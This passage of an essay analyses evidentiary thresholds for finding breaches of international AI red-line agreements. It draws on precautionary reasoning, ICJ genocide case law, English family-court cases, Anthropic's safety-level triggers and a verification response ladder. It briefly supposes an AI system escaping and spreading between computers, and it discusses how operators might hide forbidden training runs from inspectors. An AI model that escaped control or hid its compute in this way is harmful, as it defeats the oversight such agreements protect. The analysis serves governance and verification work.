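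Nobody can recall a dangerous system once it has been copied abroad, which may favour quick breach findings. But a finding is also hard to take back. The OECD text notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, and a false accusation is an example. The decision to act early should depend on whether the harm would become irreversible before better evidence arrives.

Suppose an inspection is already under way at the flagged site and will settle the matter in a month. Declaring a breach today has an expected loss of 0.73, because there is a 73% chance of a false finding, which carries a loss of 1. Waiting carries no loss if the operator complied, or if there was a hidden run but the body can still prevent the harm in a month's time. The loss is M only if there was a run and the harm becomes irreversible before the inspectors finish.

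| Chance that a real breach does irreversible harm within the month | Expected cost of waiting if M = 10 | Expected cost of waiting if M = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 27 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 134 |

If M is 10, waiting is better than declaring a breach immediately unless the chance of irreversible harm within the month is above about 27%. If M is 1,000, a chance of about 0.3% is enough to justify declaring now. The value of keeping options open therefore supports a finding on weak evidence when the danger is very large and imminent. If the forbidden run has six months left and the inspectors need one month, the same reasoning supports waiting for them.

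### When the accusation is dangerous too

Precaution can also be a reason not to accuse. A state falsely accused of building a forbidden system might leave the agreement and start building one, or expect an attack and strike first. If those outcomes are possible, both options at the data centre have a catastrophe as their worst case, and maximin either gives no answer or gives one that depends on which catastrophe somebody imagines to be slightly worse.

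Manson objected that the catastrophe principle forbids the same precautions it requires, because any precaution could itself end in catastrophe. Sunstein made a similar case in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He called them "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing, regulating strictly and everything in between all create risks.

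Defenders of precaution can reply that the two catastrophes may not be equally realistic. Gardiner's fourth condition excludes far-fetched outcomes on both sides. If silence could realistically lead to an uncontrolled system, and accusing a small cloud company could not realistically lead to war, the principle still recommends a finding. Defenders can also insist on consistency, meaning that a precaution is justified only if the same principle would not forbid it. A finding against the cloud company passes that test, but one against a nuclear-armed rival may well fail it, even on the same evidence.

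These replies defend the principle successfully in easy cases, where only one of the dangers is realistic. When both are realistic, the adjudicator has to ask which is more likely, and so needs the probabilities that the precautionary argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even rough probabilities make the objection manageable. If M is 1,000, F is 1, and one false finding in 100 leads to a disaster as bad as a missed breach, the average cost of a false finding rises from 1 to about 11, and the threshold from about 0.1% to about 1%. If one in ten leads to such a disaster, the threshold is about 9%. The flagged site, at 27%, stays above the threshold unless more than a third of false findings end that badly. Someone using the expected-cost rule can therefore accept the objection and raise the threshold, an adjustment that maximin doesn't allow.

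### Threats that are too far-fetched

If the threshold keeps falling as M grows, a frightening enough story can justify a finding on almost no evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is only a minute chance that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

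An accuser could do the same with a red line. Suppose the evidence gives a one in 10,000 chance that a site is hiding a forbidden run. If a missed breach is 1,000 times as bad as a false finding (M = 1,000), the threshold is about one in 1,000, and the evidence falls short. The accuser then says that the system might kill everyone alive, and that the loss of all future generations should count as well. If this raises M to a million, the threshold drops to about one in a million, and the chance of a breach is now 100 times the threshold even though the evidence about the site hasn't changed. Maximin is even more open to this abuse, since it needs no probability at all.

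Some of this comes from careless accounting, because M counts only the harm that a finding would avert. Suppose the catastrophe is a million times as bad as a false finding, but only one hidden run in 1,000 would cause it, and a finding has a one in ten chance of stopping it. M is then 100, and the threshold is about 1%. An accuser who raises the estimate of the catastrophe's harm should have to explain why the other figures stay the same.

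Supporters of precaution usually reply that a threat must meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate decisions where cost–benefit analysis gives no answer, observes that scholars of the principle seem to agree that a threat, however terrible, warrants precaution only if it is a realistic possibility.

A floor stops the mugger, but someone has to set it. If the floor is a probability, the adjudicator needs at least a rough estimate of the probability of a breach, which was said to be unknown. A 1% floor, the figure in US Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", would allow a finding at the flagged data centre and rule one out at every unflagged site, including the two that are hiding runs. If M is 1,000, using this floor means accepting an expected loss of 2,000 to avoid hundreds of false accusations. That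 trade-off is reasonable, but a supporter of maximin can't easily defend it.

The floor could instead require a certain kind of evidence, such as a reading from a tested instrument or a document that inspectors have authenticated. Rival states could agree on this more easily than on a percentage. The evidence must bear on whether the accused operator carried out a forbidden run. A good scientific case that such a run could produce an uncontrollable system doesn't meet the floor if only a rumour links the operator to one.

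### Precautionary triggers at Anthropic

AI companies already act on incomplete evidence about their own systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards are required. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed to stop people from using the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

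Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company hasn't established that the model is far enough below it, so doubt is enough to require them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had begun preparing anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

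Anthropic's new filters added moderate computing costs and could occasionally block legitimate questions. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But the filters covered only a narrow class of weapons-related requests, and Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Accepting limited burdens now while keeping the ability to reverse them is close to what Sunstein means by buying an option.

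The more recent case concerns a separate threshold in the policy, which covers AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet this threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

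According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before. On 10 November it told investors in a securities filing that it had now met the threshold. It said this decision reflected how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected of later models, not its observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

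A good reason to allow decisions based on expectations is that a company that waited for measurements would take its precautions late. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access as an outsider but still found the question difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Using the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, it calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Zinner writes that most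 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in early November that it had.

Anthropic has since gone further. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says the field instead needs to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

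### Accusing somebody else

These cases show that an organisation can act sensibly before it has proof. They are a poor model for breach findings, mainly because Anthropic was restricting itself. Much of the harm from any mistake would have fallen on Anthropic, so it had a reason not to exaggerate the danger. An accuser suffers little of the harm that a false finding does to the accused, and may benefit from it.

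Anthropic also didn't have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was puzzled by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that the company treats as if it had. The difference hardly matters for safeguards, because the same filters run either way, but it matters a great deal for a breach finding, which asserts that the breach happened.

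Expectations are also a poor basis for a finding of breach. A company can reasonably prepare for what it expects its next model to do, but a finding that a developer will probably cross a red line next year, however well founded, accuses it of something it has not done and might still decide not to do.

Anthropic had its own data, while the public has to rely on what the company releases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Even for the people who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A state accused of a breach would have at least as strong a reason to keep such data secret, and an innocent state might look guilty for withholding it.

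The company also writes its own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes. A party to a treaty couldn't revise a red line alone. That makes a treaty a firmer commitment, but it also means that an accused party can't correct a badly drawn line before others use it against them.

The precautionary principle was made for uncertainty about how much harm an activity will do, whereas a breach finding settles whether a party did something banned. Environmental regulators invoke the principle when they know what a factory is releasing but not how much harm it will do. The drafters of an AI red line have already taken that kind of precaution by banning a behaviour before anyone could prove that it would end in catastrophe. If the adjudicator then lowers the threshold for a finding because the behaviour is so dangerous,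 that is a second precaution, and its burden falls on a named party that may have obeyed the ban.

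## The argument that graver charges need stronger proof

International judges have long followed the opposite rule, that the graver the charge against a state, the surer they must be before they uphold it. On this view, a tribunal may accept fairly ordinary evidence that a developer filed a declaration late, but it needs overwhelming evidence before publicly declaring that a government secretly built a system that could kill millions. People who hold this view can accept that missing such a breach would be terrible, but they argue that falsely declaring one would be terrible too, and that the tribunal itself would have done that harm.

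### From Corfu Channel to Croatia

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied an early version of the rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued, among other things, that ships from Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the case, had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. It relied on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen the ships being loaded. The judges held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than this evidence gave (p. 17).

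Britain still won on a lesser charge. The judges held that Albania must have known about the minefield, because it watched that coast closely, and that it had warned nobody. They let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory, but only if the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt" (page 18). Since they required great certainty for the lesser charge too, it is hard to say how much more they required for the graver one.

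In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States claimed self-defence for its attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf, blaming Iran for a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged an American warship. The Court found the evidence insufficient for the missile (paragraph 61) and "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" for the mine (paragraph 71), but never said what would have been enough. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised this in a separate opinion. She wrote that people generally agreed a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence, but that parties had little else to tell them what would satisfy the Court (paragraph 33).

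The Court gave a fuller answer in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide during the war of 1992–95. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to whether the acts were Serbia's (paragraph 209). The judges accepted that mass killings had taken place in many parts of Bosnia. But genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and they found proof of that intent only for the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995 (paragraph 297). They then found that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed the massacre or was complicit in it.

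Serbia did lose on its duty to prevent genocide, but the Court worded the standard of proof for that charge differently. It required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (paragraph 210), which sounds less strict than "fully conclusive", although the judges didn't explain the difference. Bosnia also had different facts to prove. The duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide (paragraph 431), so Bosnia had to show that Serbia was aware of the danger and failed to use its influence. This would have been easier to prove under any standard, so we can't tell how much the looser wording helped.

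Croatia's genocide case against Serbia failed in 2015. The Court repeated the "fully conclusive" standard (paragraph 178) and held that when judges infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, that intent must be the only inference they could reasonably draw (paragraph 148). Croatia proved that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured many Croats, but the judges thought those forces might have wanted to drive people out rather than destroy them as a group. Serbia's counterclaim, about a Croatian offensive in 1995, also failed for lack of proof of intent.

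Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, notes that the debate about these cases conflates three questions: how sure the judges must be, what they may infer from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or merely knowledge. Separating them is useful for AI because some red lines do not involve intent. If a red line forbids undeclared training runs above a computing limit, an adjudicator could apply the Court's standard of proof without having to establish intent, which Croatia failed to do.

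### The judgment against Myanmar

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), issued on 19 November, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. This was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide.

The Court did so without formally lowering the standard. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic reports that paragraph 80 again requires "fully conclusive" evidence and ties the level of certainty to the seriousness of the allegation, although Judge Charlesworth had invited the Court to reconsider. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the Court said it was "fully convinced" of Myanmar's intent (paragraph 468). The standard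 still had some effect, since the Court held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged, the prevention of births (paragraph 372).

The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces committed serious human rights violations. But they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what the forces did, so an intent to destroy the Rohingya was not the only reasonable explanation. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) explains that the judges agreed that a state can have other intents alongside a genocidal one, since an army can mean both to expel a people and to destroy it, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

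In the first part of his analysis, Milanovic concludes that the Court kept its strict tests but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. He sees some validity in the dissenters' complaint that the majority followed the earlier cases in form but undermined them in practice, though he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more worried because they think the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

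If fifteen judges can agree on a standard of proof and still split nine to six on whether the evidence meets it, a numerical threshold in an AI treaty would settle less than its drafters might hope. A 95% threshold provides no method for deciding whether the probability of a breach is 97% or 60%.

### Three reasons for the rule

*Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (Bills, 2023) argues that the ICJ has never properly explained why graver charges need stronger proof. It notes that in the genocide cases the Court stressed the gravity of the allegations and the stigma attached to a finding. Supporters of the stronger standard can offer three reasons for it, each affecting a different part of the calculation. In the table, F is again the harm of a false finding and M the harm of a missed breach.

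| Reason | What it changes | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grave wrongs are rarer | The base rate | The evidence must be stronger, but the threshold stays the same |
| A false finding on a grave charge stigmatises more | F | The threshold rises if M does not rise as fast |
| A finding on a grave charge has heavier consequences | F, and often M as well | The threshold may rise or fall |

#### Rarity

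Two English child-protection cases show the problem with using rarity to raise the threshold. In *Re H* (1996), a 15-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape, and the local council then asked a civil court to take her three younger sisters into care. The judge thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth, but did not find the abuse proved. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision by three votes to two.

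Lord Nicholls, for the majority, said that the ordinary civil standard applied, so the question was whether the abuse was more likely than not to have happened. But he added that serious wrongs are generally less likely to happen than minor ones, so a court needs stronger evidence to find that a serious one probably happened. A stepfather is more likely to have lost his temper and slapped a child than to have raped her repeatedly. Lord Nicholls said expressly that this did not make the standard of proof higher.

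Bayes' theorem gives the same result. With a 50% threshold for every red line, an adjudicator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 if the base rate of breaches is 20%, as it might be for late declarations. The required ratio rises to 49 if the base rate is 2%, as it might be for hidden runs.

An adjudicator who then raises the threshold to 90% because hidden runs are rare has counted their rarity twice, though there may be other good reasons to want 90%. The required likelihood ratio rises from 49 to 441. Evidence with a ratio of 100 would make the breach about 67% likely, even after allowing for the low base rate, but the adjudicator would still not find a breach.

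Many lawyers took *Re H* to mean something stronger than Lord Nicholls had said. In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords tried to end the confusion. Lord Hoffmann wrote at paragraph 13 that there is only one civil standard of proof, which is more likely than not. Baroness Hale added at paragraph 70 that the seriousness of the allegation or its consequences does not change that standard.

She also denied that serious wrongs are always improbable. Her example, at paragraph 72, was an animal seen in Regent's Park, the London park that contains a zoo. On a lawn where people walk dogs, it is probably a dog, but next to the lions' enclosure with the door open, it may well be a lion. Similarly, perhaps only 2% of all data centres are hiding a run, but the figure would be much higher among those whose owners bought their chips through shell companies and turned inspectors away.

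Sometimes everyone agrees that the grave event happened but not on who caused it. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a child whom one of two people must have assaulted (paragraph 15). It would make no sense to reason that neither is likely to have done it because assaulting children is a serious matter. Suppose investigators find a dangerous AI system spreading between computers, and only two developers could have built it. The rarity of such escapes no longer matters, because one has happened. If nothing else distinguishes the developers, the base rate for each is 50%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 4 makes one of them 80% likely to be responsible.

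#### Stigma

The argument from stigma does concern the threshold. A government wrongly found to have filed late paperwork suffers some embarrassment, but one wrongly found to have committed genocide, or to have built a system that endangers everybody, may carry that reputation for decades, and an apology won't fully restore its good name. As Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) points out, an ICJ judgment is also final and neither side can appeal, so no higher court can correct a mistake.

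How far this should raise the threshold depends on M, which the argument from stigma leaves out. Suppose both mistakes cost 1 unit in a late-paperwork case, so the threshold is 50%. For the gravest red line, stigma raises F to 20. The possible thresholds are then very different:

| Harm of a missed breach (M) | Threshold when F = 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 9% |

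The ICJ's rule fits the top rows, where a graver charge makes a false finding much worse and a missed breach only slightly worse. Bills objects that the Court appears to emphasise the consequences for the accused state over the other interests at stake. In the genocide cases, these would include the survivors' interest in an official account of what happened to them. A body that considered only the danger of missing a breach would make the same mistake in reverse.

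Stigma also depends partly on the threshold. When the ICJ finds that a state committed genocide, people take the finding seriously because they know the court demands strong proof. If a treaty body announced breaches whenever it was 9% sure, its findings would soon carry less stigma, so F would fall along with M.

#### Consequences

A finding may lead to sanctions, compensation or, against a nuclear-armed state, escalation towards war. Supporters of the rule argue that judges should be surer before making a finding that could have such consequences. The Court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to return or replace their property, and to pay compensation where that is not enough. A state that had done nothing wrong would have good reason to resent such an order.

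Baroness Hale answered in *Re B* that the consequences are serious either way (paragraph 71). A court that wrongly finds that a parent abused a child may break up a family, while one that wrongly finds no abuse leaves the parent free to abuse this child or another. An AI regulator is in a similar position, because the same order that would ruin an innocent developer might stop a guilty one in time. The severity of the order is therefore a reason to care about both errors, and we still have to compare them.

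Consequences are also easier to change than stigma. The tribunal's finding that a state built a forbidden system will damage that state's reputation, but the treaty's drafters can decide whether the finding automatically leads to sanctions. If it doesn't, the consequences of a finding become a weaker reason for a high threshold.

### When the accused controls the evidence

Critics say the rule protects the worst violators. A state that plans a grave breach has the strongest reason to hide it, and often controls the archives, the witnesses and the territory. If judges also demand more proof because the breach is grave, the state benefits from both the hidden evidence and the higher standard.

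The argument in Bosnia's case was about the minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, which might have shown what the leadership knew and ordered. Serbia had supplied copies with passages blacked out, and the Court did not order it to produce the full text. It noted at paragraph 206 that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) argued that the Court should have required the unedited documents and, if Serbia refused, drawn inferences more freely. Even without them, Al-Khasawneh thought the evidence of Serbia's involvement in the Srebrenica genocide was "massive and compelling".

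His proposal has a precedent in *Corfu Channel*, where the judges let Britain rely on inference because it could not gather evidence on Albanian territory. The proposal doesn't require a lower threshold, because a refusal to hand over documents is itself evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent states refuse.

Suppose the operator of the flagged data centre, where the probability of a breach is 27%, turns the inspectors away, and that 90% of guilty operators would do the same. If 60% of innocent operators would also refuse, to protect trade or military secrets, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability only to about 36%. But if the treaty has a trusted procedure for protecting secrets, so that only 10% of innocent operators refuse, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to about 77%. A confidentiality procedure can therefore make a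 refusal much stronger evidence of a breach, though still well short of "fully conclusive".

Defenders of the ICJ's approach can reply that an innocent state should not have to disprove a charge just because guilty states hide evidence. Just Security, an online law journal, explains that the state bringing the case must prove every part of it. If the accused state produces no evidence, the Court examines what the accuser has produced. Without that rule, a government could accuse a rival on weak evidence and demand that the rival open its military files to answer the charge.

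Another possible reply is that The Gambia won despite Myanmar's "non-co-operation", which the Court's judgment discusses separately (paragraphs 128–131). The Court relied mainly on investigations by UN bodies. One of these bodies had used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", and the judges treated its findings with some caution but considered its methods rigorous. So an accused state that won't co-operate can still lose under a strict standard, provided competent investigators have spent years collecting evidence elsewhere. In May, before the judgment, *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) had described the Court's tests as structurally designed to make genocide findings rare.

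But the judgment is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks. If Milanovic is right that the majority weighed the evidence more flexibly than earlier judges did, The Gambia may have won partly because the majority applied the rule less strictly. The rule's critics could say they had been asking for this change.

Bills (2025) gives a less flattering explanation of the Court's caution. In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, she combines a quantitative review of the Court's practice with close study of selected cases. She concludes that its choice of standard mainly reflects sensitivity to the interests of the states that appear before it, including their sovereignty and reputation, and that the Court is most restrained when the stakes are high. The Court may have good reason for this, since states must consent to its jurisdiction and it might soon have no cases if it condemned them too readily.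 An AI treaty body would face the same pressure, because the governments with the most advanced developers would also be the ones whose membership mattered most. A threshold set high enough to keep those governments in the treaty may be too high to keep everyone else safe.

### Judging the past and stopping a danger

By the time the ICJ ruled in 2026 on killings in 2017, most of the harm could no longer be prevented. Its finding could still bring justice to the survivors, secure compensation and perhaps discourage other governments, so M was not zero.

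This largely reconciles the Court's rule with the expected-cost formula, since M includes only the harm that a finding would avert. Suppose again that stigma puts F at 20. If a forbidden run ended years ago and its system no longer exists, a finding might be worth 5 units in justice and deterrence, and the threshold is 80%. If the run is still going on and a finding would avert another 1,000 units of harm on average, M is 1,005 and the threshold is about 2%, though the charge is equally grave. A high threshold for a historical inquiry is therefore no precedent for a body trying to stop an ongoing run, at least where a finding would stop it.

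Family courts are a closer comparison than the ICJ because they examine the past in order to protect children in the future. In *Re H*, Lord Nicholls required past abuse to be proved more likely than not, but for future harm he required only a "real possibility", meaning one that a court could not sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The gravity of the harm lowered the probability required for a prediction but did not change the standard of proof for past facts.

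The two tests were connected because the majority held that a court could base its prediction only on proved facts. The alleged abuse of the eldest girl was the only reason to fear for her sisters, so when that allegation failed, the case for protecting them failed too. The two dissenting judges thought that unproved but worrying evidence could still show a real possibility of harm. Under the majority's approach, a 27% chance of a dangerous run at the flagged data centre would lead to no finding, however bad the run might be. But where inspectors have proved that a run took place and the question is what the system might do next, the same approach would let the adjudicator act on a fairly small chance of disaster.

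The duty to prevent genocide, as the ICJ described it in Bosnia's case, works in a similar way. A state must act once it should know of a serious risk, well before anybody can be sure that genocide will follow. The Court then requires a high level of certainty that the state failed in that duty. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit developers from knowingly creating a serious risk of losing control of a system. An adjudicator who was 95% sure that a developer ran a 10% risk could say so without claiming that loss of control was likely.

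The ICJ can also act before it is sure. In January 2020, more than six years before it decided whether Myanmar had committed genocide, it ordered the country to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya and to preserve the evidence. To make that order, the judges had to find that the rights The Gambia was asserting were plausible and at real and imminent risk of irreparable harm, but not that genocide had taken place.

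## The argument for varying the response and leaving the threshold alone

The fourth position generalizes the approach behind the ICJ's 2020 order on Myanmar. A body that suspects a catastrophic breach should act early and on weak evidence, but only by asking questions, inspecting or ordering a temporary pause. It should declare a breach only with the same level of proof it would want for any other red line.

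### The child and the monkey

The idea goes back to a dispute among philosophers of science in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgements, because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should want to be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

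An inspectorate that took this view would clear an operator suspected of late paperwork fairly easily, but would clear one suspected of a catastrophic run only if it was almost certain that the operator was innocent. This is close to the expected-cost argument.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. This makes it probable that the whole batch is safe, but whether it is probable enough depends on who will receive the vaccine. The same probability could be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey and too low for inoculating a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once, for everybody, will therefore apply the wrong standard for either the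 doctor or the vet. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet make their own decisions.

An inspectorate is in much the same position. One official may be deciding whether to ask the flagged data centre for its power records, while a government is deciding whether to impose sanctions on the country that hosts it. Both can use the figure of 27%. A verdict of "breach" would encourage the government to go too far, and a verdict of "no breach" might stop the official from asking for the records.

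Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 27% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 27%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without saying how probable they are.

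The 27% assumes a base rate of 2%, and the analysts who started from 0.5% and 20% reached 8% and 82%. Someone at the inspectorate has to choose which figure to report, and the consequences may influence that choice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an inspectorate that must report "low", "medium" or "high" confidence has to decide where "medium" begins. It can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by reporting the whole range and explaining that the base rate accounts for it.

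### One probability and three decisions

A body with several possible responses needs a threshold for each of them. Each step does some added harm if the operator complied and brings some added benefit if it breached, on top of the steps the body has already taken. The formula for a single threshold, cost divided by cost plus benefit, then applies to each step separately. The costs and benefits here are invented:

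| Step | Added cost if the operator complied | Added benefit if it breached | Threshold | Expected net benefit at 27% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | 1 | 50 | 2% | 12.7 |
| Temporary pause | 20 | 60 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Public finding with sanctions | 200 | 100 | 67% | −119 |

The threshold for the pause is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. At the flagged site, a 27% chance of gaining 60 gives an expected gain of about 16.1, and a 73% chance of losing 20 gives an expected loss of about 14.6, so the pause has a net expected gain of 1.5. The body should inspect the site and pause work there, but it should not declare a breach.

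The case for inspecting is much stronger than the case for pausing. An inspection would still be worthwhile if it cost an innocent operator 18 units instead of 1, but the pause would stop being worthwhile if its cost rose from 20 to 23.

The inspection also changes the probability of a breach. Suppose inspectors detect 95% of hidden runs and wrongly report one at 2% of innocent sites, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If they report a run, the probability rises from 27% to about 95%, and the body can make a finding. If they report nothing, it falls to about 1.8%, so the body lifts the pause and has no reason to inspect again.

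Across the 67 flagged sites, this policy produces about 17 correct findings and one false one, while declaring a breach at every flag would produce 18 correct findings and 49 false ones. Under this policy, one more hidden run escapes a finding and 49 innocent operators undergo an inspection and a pause, but 48 of them avoid a false public accusation.

The policy also makes the dispute over base rates less damaging. The analyst who thinks a breach is 8% likely and the one who thinks it is 82% likely both want an inspection, though the second would also take the other two steps immediately. If the inspectors report a run, the first analyst's figure rises to 81% and both support a finding. If they report nothing, the figures fall to 0.5% and 19%, and neither analyst wants a pause, though the second would like another inspection. Rival governments may therefore be able to agree on the policy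 even if they never agree on how often the other side cheats.

### Why the threshold for a finding can stay put

If the forbidden run were ten times as dangerous, the benefits of inspecting and pausing would rise to 500 and 600, and their thresholds would fall to about 0.2% and 3%. That would provide the extra caution sought by people who want a lower threshold for a finding. The threshold for a finding could stay at 67% because the pause would already have stopped the run, and the finding would add only the same benefits as before, such as a penalty and a warning to others.

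That depends on the pause working. If the operator would ignore everything short of a public finding with sanctions, only the finding can avert the catastrophe. Its added benefit might then rise from 100 to 1,000, which would lower its threshold to 17%, and the body should declare a breach at the flagged site. Leaving the threshold alone makes sense only where a milder step can deal with the immediate danger.

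A fixed threshold also keeps the meaning of a finding stable. As the legal scholar Talia Fisher explains in *Half the Guilt*, criminal law treats a finding of guilt as an assertion of factual and legal truth. If a treaty body required 90% certainty for one red line and 9% for another, it would use the word "breach" for both, but a finding on the first would be an assertion and a finding on the second would be closer to a warning.

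### What the milder steps could be

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a response ladder, an ordered set of steps, for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. They list five options, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. The inspectorate asks for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for this, so that the parties can clear up misunderstandings quickly.
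2. It investigates the suspicious company, site or staff more closely, perhaps by interviewing more employees or checking a larger sample of the chips' work. The investigation is costly, which gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.
3. It uses more intrusive methods. A routine test might reveal only whether the operator complied, to protect its secrets. The operator could now agree to a test that reveals more, and eventually let inspectors read its code.
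4. In an emergency, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose the penalty with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from committing one serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

The first four steps don't require anyone to declare a breach. Baker and colleagues don't say how probable a breach must be before each step, so the drafters of an agreement would have to decide that.

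The drafters might also have to change the order. A company whose most valuable asset is a secret algorithm might prefer a week's pause to letting foreign inspectors read its code, while a cloud provider with impatient customers might prefer the inspection. If inspection would harm an innocent operator more than a pause and bring no more benefit, inspection should have the higher threshold. The drafters could let the operator choose between the two, as long as either would remove the immediate danger.

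Another weakness of a pause is that it stops only the computers the inspectorate knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that existing methods can find most facilities with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody is hiding them. With active concealment, they can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An operator with one of these could move the forbidden run there. If that possibility halves the benefit of a pause, from 60 to 30, the threshold for a pause rises from 25% to 40%, and the flagged site no longer qualifies.

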